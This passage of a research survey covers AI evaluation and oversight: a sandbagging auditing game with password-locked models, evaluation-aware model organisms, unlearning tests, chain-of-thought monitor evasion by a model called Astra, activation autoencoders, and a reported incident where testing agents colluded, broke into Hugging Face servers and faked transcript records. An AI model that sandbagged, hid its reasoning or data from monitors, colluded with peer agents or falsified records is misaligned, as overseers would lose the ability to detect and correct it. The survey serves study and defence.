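For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering the base models closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores, although the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained on demonstrations from a stronger model, steering closed 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while demonstrations teach it new ones.

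The reasoning model was still choosing when and how to steer, so the 76% doesn't measure what the base model could achieve alone. The experiment also measured the gain against a base model with the same prompt, rather than the best prompt anyone could find. This matters because, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer (a form of prefilling) can bring it close to its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar gains with a sampling procedure guided by the base model's own output probabilities, which nearly matched reinforcement learning on several tasks in mathematics, programming and science, and outperformed it on some. Ordinary prompting had left an ability unused, but grey-box or even black-box methods were enough to find it.

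Light fine-tuning also supports the view that most of the ability is in the model before this training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), training only 13 parameters by reinforcement learning brought a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model within 5% of full fine-tuning on school word problems. Training 196 parameters kept 87% of the improvement on six harder mathematics problem sets. So few parameters can't store much mathematics, so most of it must have been in the model already. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from trained steering vectors, which recovered the mathematics scores of fully trained models.

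The size of such gains depends on the starting point. In one comparison from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a steered model averaged 25.8% on six mathematics tests and a fully trained one averaged 28.4%. The base model scored 11.7% with ordinary random sampling and 21.5% in another setting, apparently one that always takes the most probable token. Users of many models can change this setting themselves. Steering achieved 84% of the improvement from full training when measured from 11.7%, but only 62% when measured from 21.5%.

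A vector can also have different effects in two closely related models. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector for backtracking, which is when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The vector was computed from a base model's activations, but it made only the reasoning model backtrack, even though both models represent something along that direction. A steering result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

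### A game of deliberate underperformance

A model's ability is harder to find when somebody has trained the model to hide it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging. The project evaluated ten detection methods, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

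Two of the models underperformed unless the input contained a password, and the red team could use the password to prove that the models still had the ability. The red team made the first, Cedar, by training Llama-3.3-70B to reproduce the output probabilities of a much smaller Llama model. Its password was a string of otherwise unused tokens at the start of the input. When asked to count the instruments in a list of eleven, Cedar answered 8 without the password and 11 with it. Its working without the password was muddled in much the same way as that of the small model, which answered 6. The second model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was a change in the indentation of the list of tools.

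The other three models were harmless, but the red team had made two of them behave oddly to attract suspicion. The third was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger than it was. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's final estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

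| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, padded copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident deploying.

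The black-box evidence was mostly misleading. Nobody found anything suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, because its mistakes were those of a real weaker model. The blue team also gave the models examples and sixteen system prompts, looking for unexpected improvements. Cedar improved less than the harmless Yew did, and even unrelated prompts sometimes raised the harmless models' scores. Asking the models to incriminate themselves didn't work either.

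Probes did better, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The team trained deception probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the probes gave clearly higher scores on Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also raised the scores, which produced false alarms on Baobab, as the red team had intended. On Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. Maple's scores looked suspicious only because the blue team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations.

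After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights to try to disrupt whatever made the models underperform. On average, the best score with noise was 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where it was doing its best. Random noise can therefore appear to uncover a little hidden ability in a model that isn't hiding any, so experiments on hidden ability need a random control.

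Training was the most successful method. For each test, the blue team took one transcript in which Claude solved a task and fine-tuned the model on it repeatedly. This restored Cedar's performance, and the improvement on each test matched how much Cedar had been holding back. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

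But Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points. Training had therefore done more than remove the sandbagging, and treating the whole improvement as hidden ability would have overestimated that ability. The same effect caused false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Almost every model became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could copy the winning game.

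An assessor deciding whether a model is dangerous can use its score after training, whatever caused the improvement. But to accuse the model of sandbagging, the assessor needs to know how much an honest model would have gained from the same example.

An assessor can fine-tune a model without its weights if the developer offers fine-tuning through an interface, but probes and noise require deeper access. Fine-tuning does need a correct demonstration of the right task, and for open-ended research one may not exist. Training Cedar on one kind of test raised its scores on others, including a 17-point gain on hacking exercises after training on one science question. But Oak's selective sandbagging persisted after training on any other kind of test.

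The rules also favored detectors that read internals, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box methods but not these detectors. Models that react to a password may also be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform strategically, which might resist the training. The study had only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial game, so the researchers could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

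### Behaviour that depends on being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues (2025) created a harmless example by training a model to write type hints when it thought it was being tested. Type hints are notes in a program that show what kind of value each variable holds. The model treated any conversation with a fictional testing company as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report that steering this model towards deployment reduced the type hints.

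Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that also responds to ordinary signs of a test, such as a multiple-choice format. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of testing from the model's written reasoning. The symbol then gave the researchers a label for whether the model believed it was being evaluated in each answer, which studies of evaluation awareness usually lack.

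They compared two added sentences in the system prompt, one saying that the model was in deployment and the other that this was not an evaluation, with steering towards deployment. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the symbol in four of the fourteen collections of prompts they compared:

| Prompts | No change | "Deployment" in prompt | "Not an evaluation" in prompt | Steering |
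|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| Test of evaluation awareness (EvalAwareBench) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The sentence denying an evaluation did at least as well as steering in thirteen of the fourteen collections, and steering barely worked on the multiple-choice questions. Steering worked better than the sentence about deployment in all fourteen, so a researcher who had tried only that sentence would have concluded that white-box access was necessary. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the sentence about deployment was weak because a model can be in deployment and still be under evaluation.

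Prompting may work better on this organism than it would on a model that distrusts its testers. The organism learned a rule about evaluations from the documents, and a sentence saying there is no evaluation settles how that rule applies. A warier model might treat the same sentence as a sign of a test. Steering could still work on such a model, because a steering vector adds no claim for it to doubt, but this experiment doesn't test that. Researchers have also steered test awareness in released models, where they have no such label to check the result against.

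The researchers computed the vector from the original Qwen model, which had never learned what § meant, so the vector can't simply be a direction for writing or withholding the symbol. But steering the other way, towards evaluation, raised the share of real conversations with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and on one set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%. The vector had made the model act as if it were being tested in conversations where it otherwise would not. Researchers who steer a released model and see its behaviour change therefore can't conclude that it had already recognised the test.

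The same direction worked well for steering but was useless for detecting recognition. AxBench found the opposite, a good detector that made a poor steering vector. The direction's AUROC for predicting the symbol, just before the model began to reason, was between 0.44 and 0.49 in three collections. It reached 0.93 on the reasoning problems, but the opening word of those prompts was almost enough to predict the answer. The best of the other internal methods reached a median AUROC of 0.72, still too low to rely on.

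### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. They usually test the result by asking the model about the subject and checking whether its answers contain anything useful. Cedar would have passed this test. A model can stop giving correct answers while keeping the knowledge it needs to produce them, and the sandbagging researchers mention that careless unlearning could create a sandbagging model by accident.

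In a weight-level test, researchers train the model further and measure how quickly it regains the removed knowledge. Any capable model will learn a subject from enough training material, so they must compare its speed with that of a model whose training data excluded the subject from the start.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared filtering with unlearning by counting the training steps each model needed to predict text on the removed subject as well as a model that had never had anything removed. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps, roughly as many as learning the subject from scratch, while a model that had been through a standard unlearning method needed only 50. The unlearned model must have kept much of its knowledge of the subject, although asking it questions might not have revealed this.

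The evidence is stronger when the extra training doesn't include the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover such material after training on separate, harmless data. A model retrained from scratch without the material should not recover it, because neither the model nor the new data contains it.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that the further training in such tests may itself supply the information, if the model can work out from the harmless data what it was supposed to have forgotten. The speed of recovery also changed considerably with the format of the data, so the same model could pass one version of the test and fail another. Comparison with a clean model trained in exactly the same way answers much of the objection, because the clean model would benefit from the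 same hints.

Unlearning tests can also mislead through their choice of facts. Many tests first teach a model invented facts and then remove them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, knowledge added by fine-tuning collapses much faster than knowledge from the original training. An unlearning method that works on invented facts may therefore fail on chemistry the model learned from thousands of documents.

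A slow recovery is harder to interpret than a fast one. *DETER* (2026) filtered the training data and also suppressed the subject during the original training. The resulting models were much harder to teach the subject than models trained only on filtered data. Since a model trained on well-filtered data has little of the knowledge to begin with, the extra delay probably comes more from resistance to learning than from a further loss of knowledge. A model may also recover slowly because it is damaged in general and learns everything more slowly. *Beyond Data Filtering* therefore also compares models treated with its removal method to less fully trained models that are equally weak on other subjects.

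An unlearning method that only stops a model from answering may give some protection if people can reach the model only through a chat window. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, anyone can train the model further. Customers can also do this with a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning, though the developer can inspect the training data and refuse the job. In both cases, testing the model only by asking it questions leaves out further training, the most obvious way to get the knowledge back.

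## Internal states and written reasoning in released models

The researchers who built Cedar and Oak could prove what those models were hiding, but nobody has such proof for a model that a company releases. A released model that behaves well in a test may behave well in general, or it may have recognised the test. The best evidence about its motives available without access to its internals is usually its chain of thought, where it may write down a reason before it acts. A method that reads activations adds something only if it finds what the chain of thought leaves out.

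### What the chain of thought gives away

In 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions, because the model often wrote down its plan. The researchers then rewarded the model for reasoning that the monitor approved of. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

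Guan and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests from this kind of comparison, and OpenAI now uses them on new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one model does a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed the first model's answer, which steps led to the solution, or whether the first model cheated. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score is roughly the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of positive cases and correctly leaves 80% of negative cases unflagged scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

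Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and they generally improved as the model wrote more. Actions alone are enough to detect many severe kinds of misbehaviour, because a highly destructive command is evidence of misbehaviour whatever the reason for it. They are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, where a deliberate failure looks like an unintentional one.

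### Reasons that models leave out

A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The researchers didn't need the models' internals to discover this, because they could compare answers with and without the hint.

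Even on-topic reasoning may have little effect on the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each written step influenced the final prediction. This influence ended at about step 5 of 6 in school word problems and at steps 9 to 11 of 12 in bracket-matching problems. Later steps had almost no effect or made the prediction worse, although the models' activations still followed the logic of the task. The last steps of a chain of thought can therefore appear to produce an answer that the model has already reached.

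### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra more often writing little or no reasoning. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared long chains of thought of equal length, but on others it remained. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In impossible programming tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the rule.

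Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. In one test, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in places such as acrostics and image metadata, whereas Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, so the monitor caught Astra more often.

Astra can also do more without writing its reasoning down, and has more control over what it does write:

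| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about its chain of thought (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability, measured by the UK's AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Sandbagging caught by a chain-of-thought monitor, after an instruction to evade it | nearly 100% | below 11% |

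The third row, also from the AI Security Institute, is a time horizon, the length of competition problem that a model solves 50% of the time with no written steps. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training. If the increase is real, Astra can solve harder problems without writing anything down, which leaves a monitor less to read.

One of OpenAI's tests of control asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI doesn't know why this control increased, but is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning directly. That would rule out the most obvious explanation after Baker and colleagues' result.

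OpenAI also doubts that Astra's architecture is responsible. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the model as a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers more than once and so allows more computation before each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until models did most of their reasoning where nobody could read it.

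### When Astra tries to evade a monitor

The researchers tested how well Astra could evade a monitor by telling it to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected every successful attack. When they also told Astra that such a monitor was in use, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor detected substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks included no written reasoning. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still detected every successful attack.

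Access to both reasoning and actions helped less with detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of programming tasks and to avoid detection. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor, which reads both reasoning and actions, flagged 2.1% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

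Astra couldn't hide long reasoning, though. The researchers asked it to write software while secretly solving a maths problem hard enough to need at least 1,000 tokens. A monitor with the full record always detected the extra work. Evasion may therefore be limited to misbehaviour that takes little written reasoning.

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests in which the researchers told Astra to misbehave or evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days, found that the model mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for that reason, Apollo does not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading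 the chain of thought.

### From an activation to text and back

Anthropic has used one such method on its own models. A natural language autoencoder is made of two modules that start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. The first module, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second module, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. The training error is the squared distance between the two:

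error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers train the reconstructor by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser draws its words at random, and a gradient cannot pass through the draws, so they train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for text that lets the reconstructor closely approximate h.

They report quality as the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

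If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the share of variation recovered is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models recovered between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text did not capture at least a fifth of the variation.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two modules could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The finished explanations show little sign of a code, since paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French barely reduced the share recovered.

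### What the explanations showed about Claude

The explanations were most useful where a transcript showed what a model had done but not why. In one pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the researchers rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Anyone reading the transcript could see the omission but couldn't tell whether the model had planned to deceive the user.

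The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Circuit tracing supported the explanations' account of where 491 came from. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the question, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's result.

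During a training run, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and put a variable at the top of the script declaring that it had not. A text monitor could catch the false declaration. The model had written nothing about a grader, but the explanations described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, which added an apparent motive.

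To test a motive more directly, the researchers used a toy example. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number, so changing the prompt was enough to show that the formula influenced its answer.

In a further experiment with the autoencoder, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They took the difference between the two outputs and added a vector in that direction to the model's activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Because the edit did not specify which number to choose, this result is evidence that the explanation had captured something the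 model used in its decision. A similar edit, which replaced a rabbit with a mouse in the plan for a rhyme, worked only about half the time.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts Claude in an invented company where an engineer plans to replace it. Claude also learns that the engineer is having an affair, and the test is whether it will blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test. But an explanation of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

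Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found recognition of a test in any of the 50 explanations. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Stated recognition exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test.

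Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations indicated recognition in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while programming, and in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website.

A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 readings is positive, so these percentages depend on the number of readings and don't estimate how strongly the model believed it was in a test. If one reading in a thousand were a false alarm, and the errors were independent, false alarms alone would make about 5% of transcripts count as aware. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

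In the blackmail test, the explanations also showed the model's suspicion less often than the model stated it in its text, so a text monitor worked better there. The 50 explained tokens came from answers several thousand tokens long, so most fell outside the passage where the model raised the subject. But sampling doesn't fully explain the misses, because even explanations of tokens near that passage did not show the suspicion.

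No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should have. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same in all eleven evaluations tested, though some differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from recognition moved the measure in the expected direction in six evaluations. The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because steering can itself create signs of recognition, as it did in Donnelly and colleagues' model organism.

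Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation is simpler and might find the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this option but prefer the autoencoder because the question may prompt the model to put together clues it had not considered at the time, and because a deceptive model could lie. Both arguments are reasonable, but they do not show how much the autoencoder finds that asking would miss.

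A model may behave better when it recognises a test, even if it does not say so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that suppressing internal representations of testing moderately increased misbehaviour in some tests. This suggests that ordinary test results can be too favourable. But suppressing these representations can also change behaviour in other ways, so the increase does not measure how the model would act outside a test.

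### The hidden objective again

The researchers also returned to the auditing game in which a model exploits known errors in reward models, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigating agent. Anthropic reports that the agent identified the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder and no training data, and in fewer than 3% without an autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read explanations of the model's activations, and found the choice described as a known bias of reward models.

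This is one of the clearer gains from reading activations in an audit, since the earlier successes in this game had depended on access to the training data. But the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. When it could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also didn't help the agent find significantly more of the model's odd habits, but it did help the agent connect those habits to their common cause.

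Some of the information may also have come from the verbaliser itself. The researchers trained it on general text, but it started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Its explanations sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study. Starting from a copy makes it harder to know whether an explanation came from the activation, a problem that Li and colleagues found in older verbalisers. It doesn't invalidate the result, because an auditor can make such a copy of any model whose weights are available.

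The choice of layer mattered too. When an autoencoder was trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, its output mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The successful autoencoder used a layer just before the middle, where earlier research had located the relevant feature. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would have to find the right layer themselves.

### Errors and repetition by outsiders

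Autoencoders' explanations regularly contain made-up details. One explanation of the rhyme about a rabbit wrongly gave the words "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on passages of ordinary text, claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

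These rules of thumb come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what a model suspects or intends cannot be checked this way and might be wrong more often or for different reasons, so Anthropic tries to confirm important findings by other methods before trusting them. When Karvonen and colleagues tested autoencoders on open models, the explanations did not improve predictions of what had caused a behaviour.

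Outsiders can repeat very little of the work on Claude. The researchers released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so anyone can study the method, but only Anthropic and those it gives access can read the activations of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Even the odd-number behaviour, which needs only a prompt, apparently does not appear through the public interface, because it depends on technical settings. By contrast, the AI Security Institute independently measured Astra's control over its chain of thought and found the same large increase over Sol that OpenAI had.

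### Whether models can hide from a probe

If models can increasingly control what they write, activation monitors will be a useful alternative only if models cannot also control their activations. Models have some control over them. When Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, the correct number appeared in its activations. Reading the activations revealed a calculation that the text did not contain. But a model that can produce an internal state when asked might also be able to suppress one.

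Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They adapted neurofeedback, a method from brain research in which people watch a signal from their own brain and learn to change it. A model writes a sentence, and software computes a score from the model's activations. The next message gives the model that score and an instruction to produce a higher or lower one.

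When models could choose their sentences, some moved the score by as much as 24 points on a 100-point scale. But another model of similar ability moved it just as far by writing sentences for the first model to process. The models had probably learned from the scores which sentences worked, and that requires no special access to their own activations.

The researchers then kept the sentence the same, so that only the model's processing of it could change the score. Seven of ten open models showed no control over the score, and the other three could shift it by up to 2 points. In a further test with eight models and six safety monitors, including one for deception, no model learned to lower a monitor's score on a sentence that the monitor would flag, though one learned to raise it.

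These models, which have between 9 and 32 billion parameters, have much more trouble controlling their activations than Astra has controlling its chain of thought. A larger model might do better, and other methods can also weaken a probe. Baldelli and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning taught models to evade activation monitors. They also cite a study in which telling models not to think about a named concept while copying a sentence made probes miss the concept in most trials.

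### The attack on Hugging Face

The most thorough investigation of a released model's motives so far relied almost entirely on text. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. About 5% of the agents were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

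The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each had to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

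METR concludes from the agents' messages that their main motive seems to have been to understand the scoring program, not to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed an answer key. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked. They were wrong about the scoring program, since OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag.

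The chains of thought also showed that agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought research into cheating would be useful to all of them, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. When they discussed tampering with their transcripts, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people.

Investigators could learn this much because the agents wrote so openly. Some agents found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, all apparently small trials. But the agents did not seem to try to disguise their chains of thought, even though the same scorer could have read them. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. An investigator would learn less from a model that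 wrote as little as Astra sometimes does.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing, and it made mistakes that the investigators noticed only later. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

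They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Query access alone would have let them change the circumstances, for example by giving agents only solvable tasks, and see whether the agents still joined an attack. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry METR wants, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. That would require training records and probably earlier versions of the model, as well as anything its activations could reveal.

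Activations might have helped answer the narrower question of whether the agents acted on the reasons they wrote down. Someone with the weights could recompute the activations from the transcripts, though many transcripts have small gaps. Natural language autoencoders become impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, which is 1% of a million-token transcript, so investigators would have had to use the text first to choose which passages to examine.

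## What access outside assessors get, and what researchers argue for

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw what OpenAI agreed to show them, and most outside assessors are in a similar position. A model's developer decides whether they can only query the model or can also read its hidden reasoning, examine its training records or study its activations. Researchers disagree about how much access a serious assessment requires, partly because they disagree about how much anyone can learn from a model's internals.

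### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues object that an assessor who can only send queries has to judge the whole product at once. If a request for malware fails, the assessor may not know whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters once a user gets around the filter. Results also depend on which queries the assessor chose, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. When a query reveals a failure, it mainly helps the developer train the model further on that example, which may leave the cause in place.

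Gradients also let an assessor build strings of apparent gibberish that make a model fail, which neither a person nor a search for natural sentences would be likely to find. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. This shows that white-box methods can find effective attacks, but also that outsiders can sometimes find them without white-box access to the target model, by using a substitute.

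An assessor with full access could attack the activations by searching for a small change in a middle layer that makes the model misbehave. Failing to find one is better evidence of safety than a failed search over prompts, because the assessor had more freedom. However, a successful search may find activations that no real prompt produces.

Later experiments give this case mixed support. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar after prompts had failed, but most of the interpretability tools in AuditBench and Pando added little to what investigators learned by asking questions. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data and internal documents, and their examples for this are hard to dispute. For instance, researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

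### Queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that anything further should require a specific reason. Black-box queries expose no code or data. Auditors can reuse the same test after the developer retrains the model, and it costs little enough to repeat. They can also test situations that have not yet arisen. But they cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. For these questions, Cen and Alur suggest adding other evidence, such as output probabilities or access to related open models. They think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that must work for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

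Their view of an audit as a statistical test also helps to decide how much access an audit needs. An auditor can use queries alone to test the assumption that a hiring program treats men and women alike. The auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, counts how often the decisions differ, and rejects the assumption if the difference is too large to be chance. New York City already requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. To test whether a developer followed its own safety plan, an auditor needs documents and interviews, because queries can't show this.

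This approach is sensible for a hiring program, which does not notice that an auditor is testing it. A language model might.

### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, gives evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, as the main reason for deeper access. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which it considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Apollo also cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes and an activation verbaliser found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%.

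Apollo therefore asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its models to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

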